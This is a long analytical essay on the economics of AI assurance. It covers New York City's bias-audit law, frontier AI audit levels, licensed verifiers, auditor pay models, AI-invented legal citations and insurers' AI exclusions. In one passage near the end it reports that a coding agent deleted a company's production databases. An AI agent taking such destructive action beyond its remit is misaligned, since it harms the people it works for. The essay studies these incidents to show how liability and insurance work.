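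Groves and her co-authors interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who expected regulation and market forces to drive the growth of the AI assurance profession. Because Britain and the United States are both moving towards deregulation, the report advises the industry to show clients how assurance helps them win customers and revenue. That advice is sensible marketing, but a client who buys an audit to close a sale mostly wants a pass, as clients do with SOC 2 reports.

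Investors, insurers and corporate buyers may be better customers because they can lose money when an AI system fails. The trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) that all three have begun to ask for evidence of assurance.

The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists "What creates real demand for external AI assurance" among five core questions for 2026. The Partnership's assurance working group includes people from Microsoft, Mastercard and the British government. If a group this well placed still has to ask, probably nobody has a convincing answer yet.

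### New York City makes audits compulsory

A government can create demand by requiring audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine those tools every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

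The audit's main result is an impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants purely by a software score therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% doesn't. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and outsiders can't see the weights. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*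 says that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or kept their audit private. The title refers to this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell compliance from a violation.

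Employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If publishing a bad ratio added a one-in-ten chance of a $6 million discrimination case, the expected cost would be $600,000, so not publishing would be cheaper even for an employer certain to get the maximum fine. This may partly explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

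*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits, found in a search that ran until November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, although the law wouldn't cover all of it.

The audits they found were also weak evidence of fairness. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the ratios exclude them. In the example above, suppose another 30 applicants left their sex blank and the tool advanced six of them. If all 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74 instead of 0.84. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore reject every woman and still report a perfect ratio of 1.

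The city has no central register of audits, so Gerchick and her co-authors spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the earlier results.

### What the comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,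 by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city told one test caller to complain to the employer.

The department reviewed 32 companies that researchers had already identified as having published audits, so it was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. A company that published nothing wouldn't have been on the list, and an employer who noticed this might reasonably conclude that publishing an audit was riskier than not publishing one.

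The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and stricter reviews of audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. DLA Piper, which advises employers, expects stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, say enforcement could become stricter if the department keeps its promises. Even then, an employer that stays silent would face little risk of enforcement unless someone complained.

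The law created some work for auditors, but requiring an audit isn't enough if the buyer can decide that the requirement doesn't apply. State bills described by Fisher Phillips would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and software makers, so people harmed by a biased tool could enforce the law themselves.

### Grading the audit as well as the AI

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of these systems use only public information. When developers share more, they can often influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

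Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

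Published levels could help buyers tell careful certificates from lax ones by showing how thorough each audit was meant to be. An auditor could still charge for level 2 and do the work of level 1, so the paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects company auditors. It recommends that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which for AI could be within days or weeks.

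The paper calls for rules against shopping for a lenient auditor and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business from these proposals. To their credit, they also want someone to inspect the auditors.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private checkers more power. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could set rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators to check that they achieved the outcome. Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving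 the rules to industry would put political choices in private hands. Clark works at the AI company Anthropic.

The government might require hiring tools not to discriminate and then check whether each regulator's clients met that standard. This would fix a gap in the New York law, which requires a measurement but no particular result.

Several American proposals use a related design, the independent verification organisation (IVO). This is a private body that a government licenses to check AI systems or their developers against safety standards. The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. Virginia has ordered a study of it, and other governments have gone further:

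| | Who gets checked | What follows from the check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | companies that volunteer | certification helps the company in court but isn't a complete shield | enacted in spring 2026, with up to five IVOs |
| California's SB 813 | developers that volunteer | developers that meet the standards get a shield from liability | failed in the 2026 session |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | the largest frontier developers, by law | the IVO reports to federal overseers | introduced in the House in July 2026 |

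### Who picks the verifier

Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its own IVO. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law & AI objects that this is another case of the client-pays model. The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong.

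The objection is stronger because there are few frontier developers. If five IVOs shared ten developers, each IVO would average two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. DeAngelo's argument that a big auditor can risk offending a client doesn't work when no auditor has many clients.

Fathom, a supporter, partly answers this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026). It favours licensed verifiers with protections against conflicts of interest, and criticises an OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without such protections. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better than the compulsory one. That fits the evidence from Chile, where a second licensed inspection firm made the first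 more lenient.

Fathom also wants verifiers to test the AI models themselves, using their own tools, instead of confirming that a company has kept its promises. This would make the checks more informative but wouldn't change who pays for them. A scheme that Anthropic proposed in June is closer to the Gujarat reform, in which a central fund paid the auditors. According to Fathom, Anthropic's scheme includes pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards against shopping for lenient ones.

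### Paying auditors whose quality is hidden

A licensing scheme works best if the government can tell good auditors from bad ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models what happens when it can't. Every AI company in the model must have an auditor. A careful auditor spends extra on tools and staff and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A careless auditor never catches one. Clients' fees don't cover the extra cost, so auditors choose to be careless unless the government pays them to be careful. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to behave safely, which is plausible because they watch the auditor work. Over time, companies and auditors copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

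Suppose careful auditing costs an extra $100,000 per company and the government offers a $200,000 bounty for each unsafe company caught. While companies are unsafe, a careful auditor expects $120,000 in bounties per company, a net gain of $20,000. But companies with careful auditors soon become safe. The auditors then earn no bounties, lose $100,000 per company and become careless again. The companies notice and go back to cutting corners. The public still sees that companies are audited, so the scheme gives what the paper calls "a false impression of safety".

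The paper's alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from those who miss an unsafe company. With a payment of $120,000, the results look like this:

| | Careful auditor, safe company | Careless auditor, unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of $200,000 per catch | −$100,000 | $0 |
| $120,000 for every audit, returned after a miss | +$20,000 | $0 |

Paying auditors when they find nothing looks wasteful, but in this model it is what keeps the companies safe.

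This depends on the government finding out about every miss. If it discovers only half of them, a careless auditor keeps $60,000 on average, more than a careful one earns. The payment would then have to exceed $200,000 for careful work to be worthwhile. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it would have to exceed $1 million. Gujarat found misses by sending engineers to repeat the measurements. For an AI system whose mistakes stay hidden for years, the government might have to build much of the testing capacity that it hoped private auditors would supply.

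In the model, paying for careful audits also slows companies down for little benefit when the risk from AI is low. The payments work less well with ten AI companies than with 50, so they may work poorly in a market as concentrated as frontier AI.

### When few users understand the certificate

Even honest auditors might not lead companies to build better AI. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two providers that each choose between a fast, cheap AI system and a slower, more reliable one. The reliable provider can buy a certificate that is always truthful, but only some users understand it, and the rest judge by price and speed.

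In a hypothetical market of a million users, reliability is worth $10 to each user, the delay costs each user $1, and the reliable model costs $2 more per user to run. The reliable model therefore creates $7 of extra value per user. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, reliability raises what users will pay by an average of only $3, which the delay and the extra running costs cancel out. A provider that spent $1 million on developing the reliable model would get none of it back, even though serving half the market would create $3.5 million of value. Both providers therefore stay with the unreliable model, a situation Zhang and his co-authors call a "quality trap".

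If 60% of users understood the certificate, the first provider to switch would earn about $1.05 million more, just enough to cover the development cost. This assumes that users' loyalty to their favourite provider is worth up to $10 to them. Liability could make switching equally profitable even if only 30% of users understood the certificate, provided that harm from the unreliable model cost its provider $3 per user in expected damages.

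A ban on the unreliable model would also work here. Each provider would have to spend $1 million, and users would gain $7 million, for a net benefit of $5 million. But if reliability were worth only $4 to each user, as it might be for casual drafting, the ban would cause a net loss of $1 million. Zhang and his co-authors therefore favour minimum standards for uses such as medicine, where mistakes are harmful and hard to spot.

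The model assumes, pessimistically, that users who don't understand certificates never become suspicious of a product without one, whereas the buyers in Lizzeri's model assumed the worst. A hospital's purchasing department would probably ask why a certificate was missing, so the trap should be less of a problem when the buyers are professionals. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that certifiers never lie.

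Zhang and his co-authors suggest reducing liability for providers that pass an audit, much as Connecticut's pilot does. This could backfire if the audit is easy to pass. Suppose a lenient verifier certifies the unreliable model, and the certificate cuts a provider's expected damages from $3 per user to $1. Switching to the reliable model would then bring in only about $340,000. Neither provider would spend $1 million to build the reliable model, and both could sell the unreliable one with a certificate.

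## Liability and insurance as reasons to check

A company that has to pay for the harm its work causes has a reason to check that work even if no customer asks for a certificate. Suppose a $3,000 check would cut the chance of a $1 million harm from 2% to 1%. The check prevents $10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But a firm will buy it only if the firm bears more than 30% of the harm, and skipping it otherwise is the under-checking in Catalini and colleagues' model.

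A firm can bear less than 30% even if the law makes it liable for everything:

| The firm's situation | Share of the harm it bears | What the check saves it | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | 100% | $10,000 | yes |
| Half the victims sue, and half of those win | 25% | $2,500 | no |
| It has only $200,000 to lose | 20% | $2,000 | no |
| It pays in full 13 years later and could earn 10% a year in the meantime | 29% | $2,900 | no |
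| It has full insurance at a flat price | 0% | $0 | no |

Courts could address the problem in the second row by awarding each successful plaintiff four times the harm suffered. This wouldn't help in the third row, because the firm has no more money to take. In the last row, the insurer pays for the harm, so it has the reason to want a check.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had to answer for their work long before AI, so they are a good test of whether liability leads to checking. If it doesn't lead lawyers to check their citations, it is unlikely to lead to checking for something like a diet book. In American courts, the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for every citation in it, whatever tool produced it. The other side's lawyers are paid partly to find mistakes, and the judge can impose a penalty during the case. It is also easy to look up whether a court decision exists.

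In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they stood by the decisions and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world that deal with such inventions, known as hallucinations. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

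Charlotin doesn't think this is very many. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts 367 such cases in American federal courts in 2025. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 civil cases were pending in those courts that year, so there was roughly one such case for every 1,700 pending. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed.

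Most of the penalties are small. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers by October. Of these, only 158 listed a sum of money and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. People who represented themselves accounted for another 885 entries.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the American figures by year:

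| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a fine | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a fine has halved, although Langham, who writes for the Maryland State Bar Association, sees a crackdown in these numbers. People representing themselves made up about 60% of cases in both years, so a change in who got caught doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still have been waiting for a penalty.

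The totals also depend heavily on a few cases. ComplexDiscovery reports at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, of which $250 came in February. About $109,700 of the quarter's total came from one lawyer's conduct in Oregon, and $30,000 came from a single federal appeal.

Suppose a lawyer spends $500 of time checking the citations in a brief. An unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented decision, and someone notices half the time. If 27% of those cases end in a $3,000 fine, in line with Vaquill's count, skipping the check costs the lawyer about $20 in expected fines. The fine alone would justify the check only if it were about $74,000 or more. But if the lawyer also loses $30,000 of business whenever a judge exposes an invented citation, the expected cost of skipping the check rises to about $770, more than the cost of checking. People who represent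 themselves have no legal business to lose. Checking is also harder for them because, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out, they often can't get into the commercial legal databases.

Judges also tend to punish lawyers for how they behave after getting caught. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages honesty, but it also gives a lawyer who is ready to apologise less to fear from skipping the check.

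Some penalties now go to the people who did the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. UIC Law Library describes a Chicago case in which a law firm had to pay $49,500 towards the other side's fees. This differs from the client-pays model because these checkers gain by finding faults.

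### Are the cases becoming rarer?

Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The fall from the first quarter to the third is less certain than it looks, because many decisions enter the database late. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 2,203 cases this October, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, about a third more than the database held at the end of December 2025. The most recent quarters probably have the most cases still to be added. Even so, the fourth quarter's weekly rate has been little more than half the third quarter's, a large gap for late entries to fill.

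Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Princeton CITP found no consistent fall in hallucination rates across OpenAI's GPT models, and Demir cites research in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than a model from mid-2024. But OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.1, so Charlotin could still be right about the recent cases. If he is, penalties explain little of the decline. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem had persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. *Who Checks the Citations?* adds that courts imposed harsher sanctions because lighter ones hadn't worked.

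The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. In 933 of the cases Demir counted, someone cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) also warns about false quotations, which are harder to discover than invented cases. A person or a program has to read the cited decision to catch these errors.

A first check by machine costs almost nothing. Demir gave AI models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several statements described what a cited case had decided. The four cheapest models cost less than seven cents per 1,000 questions, but they are not reliable enough to work alone. When none of the statements was right, even the most cautious model picked one 30% of the time. It rejected all the statements in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

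In science, where false citations rarely lead to a fine, the counts are much higher than in court. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references, and that journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. The comparison is loose, because Charlotin counts only court cases where someone noticed the false citation. But it suggests that opponents and judges help limit false citations, even if the fines are small.

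### Deloitte's partial refund

A consulting firm's client can ask for its money back. In October 2025, Deloitte refunded the Australian government just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The contract was for a review of the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had raised the alarm after the department published Deloitte's report. The errors included references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). The department said the substance of the review still stood.

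Suppose checking every reference would have cost Deloitte A$10,000. If the refund was the only penalty, checking was worth the money only if the chance of getting caught otherwise was above 10%. The client had published the report without noticing the errors, so a consultant might reasonably have guessed that the chance was lower.

The bad publicity may have cost Deloitte more than the refund did, but it didn't stop the same thing from happening elsewhere. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) described a report by another of the big four accounting firms that was full of AI hallucinations. These firms also sell audits of other companies' AI.

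Penalties for lawyers and consultants are small and rare, but not especially slow. A lawyer can be penalized within months of filing a brief, while a patient harmed by bad medical software might need years to discover and prove the cause.

### Insurers who inspect

An insurer that covers the whole $1 million harm in the first example expects to pay $20,000 in claims per client. If it spends $3,000 on the check, it expects to pay $10,000 in claims, for a total of $13,000. It can then charge $16,000 and undercut a rival that doesn't check. The insurer also has a reason to be strict that Chile's inspection stations didn't have, because it has to pay the claim if it passes a dangerous client.

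But a liability insurer covers only what its client would have to pay. If the client would bear just 20% of the harm, the check saves the insurer $2,000 and costs $3,000, so the insurer doesn't buy it either. Insurance mostly passes on the demand for checking that liability already creates. It can add to that demand if the insurer has inspectors who do the job more cheaply. At $1,500 a check, the share of the harm the client must bear before the insurer would buy the check falls from 30% to 15%.

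Steam boilers are the classic example. They often exploded in the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people on the Mississippi. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and for much of its history it spent more on inspections than on claims. Boilers suit this arrangement because engineers can see corrosion, explosions are obvious, and a fault in one boiler doesn't make others explode at the same time.

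Fire insurers did something similar for electrical goods. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year, with insurers' money, he started the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Manufacturers later began paying for the tests, so UL now also uses the client-pays model. Its mark has kept a good reputation, perhaps because many of the insurers, shops and building inspectors who rely on it would suffer if UL became lenient.

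### Do insurers reduce risk or just price it?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do, because insurers collect data on losses and compete to price risk correctly. An insurer can charge careful clients less, turn away careless ones and make safety measures a condition of cover.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often price or exclude a risk without reducing it. An insurer that expects to pay $20,000 in claims for a client can profit by charging $25,000, without making the client any safer. If it pays for research into preventing losses, its rivals can copy the results. A client it has helped become safer can also move to a cheaper insurer the next year.

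For a long time, cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches, supported this reply. Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, and others adjusted the price for the client's revenue or industry. Only the more sophisticated ones also considered the client's security, so at the others a careless company could pay the same as a careful competitor.

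After ransomware attacks caused them heavy losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. This supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument, but the change came roughly two decades after the first cyber policies.

Insurers also protected themselves through the wording of their policies. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey court sided with Merck in 2022. Later that year Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its insurers to exclude major state-backed cyberattacks explicitly, which reduced their risk without improving anyone's computer security.

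### The large insurers back away from AI

Older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover the losses it causes. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform whose failure disrupts a company's supplies, a loss that cyber or property insurance might cover.

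In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American insurers use for general business liability, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, names W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April. A review found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year, but these are records of filings with state regulators and don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. In July, one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance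 Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to insurance for company directors and for professional mistakes. It rules out claims over almost any use of AI, and even over a client's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. An insurer with this exclusion has little financial reason to find out whether its clients check AI output, because it won't pay for errors they miss.

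Exclusions can still lead clients to do more checking themselves. In the first example, the firm with full insurance had no reason to buy the $3,000 check. If its insurer excludes the harm and the firm is big enough to pay for that harm itself, it will buy the check. A firm with only $200,000 still won't, and its victims will lose the insurance money that would have compensated them.

It isn't clear how far the exclusions reach, since no leading court case has interpreted them. If a factory uses AI to help investigate an accident, misses the cause, and a second worker gets hurt, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of AI. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026) argues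 in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the American government should help build a proper market for AI insurance.

### Start-ups that check and insure

Several smaller companies want to fill the gap, and some combine insurance with a check. AIUC has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed security and reliability standard for AI agents (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026). Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all the AI agents a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Harbor's plan is the closest to boiler insurance, since the same company would monitor the agents and pay if they fail.

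S&P Global interviewed the head of Testudo, a start-up that wants to enter the AI insurance market early because it expects AI to affect every kind of insurance. In November, Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Companies already use agents without knowing whether they are insured, so Neely's claim that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one" is too strong. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. Salangsang (2026) uses the incident in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* to show how hard it can be to tell which policy would cover such a loss.

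These companies can also cover only a limited amount. AIUC's pitch, as Neely describes it, is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, which is five times what AIUC has raised. Insurance start-ups usually get larger insurers to carry most of the risk, so they depend on the same industry that is introducing the exclusions. Buyers also learn how good a policy is only after making a claim, and neither Harbor nor Cowbell's new policy has had much time to build a record of paying claims.

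### Why AI is hard to price

Insurers base prices on past losses, and AI agents have few on record. Suppose 100 clients go a year without a loss. The true chance of a loss could still be as high as 3% a year, so a fair price for $1 million of cover might be anything up to $30,000. AI models also change so often that last year's losses may be of little use in predicting this year's.

AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. But many of these suits don't help an insurer estimate how often an AI agent will delete a database. Patent and copyright claims, for example, made up 23% of the cases Gallagher studied.

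A second problem is that many clients can suffer the same failure at once. Lyons describes an AI vision system on a production line that is slightly out of adjustment and passes an entire defective batch, which leads to thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not their losses are connected, but the worst year is very different:

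| | Clients fail independently | All clients fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per client | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money the insurer must have available | about $20 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of keeping that money available, at 5% a year, per client | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Price that covers both | $11,000 | $60,000 |

Clients who all use the same AI model fall somewhere between the two columns, and the insurer doesn't know where. Checking each client wouldn't help much if the fault is in the model they share.

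Insurers usually cap what they will pay for very large harms. The cap makes the policy affordable but weakens the insurer's reason to check. With a $1 million cap, the insurer would bear only a thousandth of a $1 billion harm.

### Selling guaranteed results

Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to sell insured results instead of tools. This seems most realistic where mistakes are small, fairly common and independent of one another. Suppose a legal research company promises $3,000 for every invented citation its tool produces, and one citation in 10,000 is invented. The guarantee costs the company an average of 30 cents per citation. The company would soon learn from the claims whether its estimate of the error rate was right, and the payouts would give it a good reason to keep checking citations.

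A guarantee is harder to fund when all of a company's customers could suffer the same failure. To guarantee $1 million to each of 1,000 customers, the company would need $1 billion. Capping the guarantee at $10,000 each would reduce that to $10 million, but the company would then bear only 1% of the harm, far below the 30% that made the $3,000 check worth buying. The guarantee might still reassure customers, even though it would give the company almost no reason to check.

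Established insurers hold decades of failure records, which Catalini and colleagues thought would give them an advantage. But those records contain few AI failures, and an insurer that excludes AI losses won't collect many more. Lyons points out, however, that after insurers excluded cyber losses, a market in separate cyber policies boomed. The large insurers may return to AI in the same way, after start-ups have paid the early claims and learned from them.
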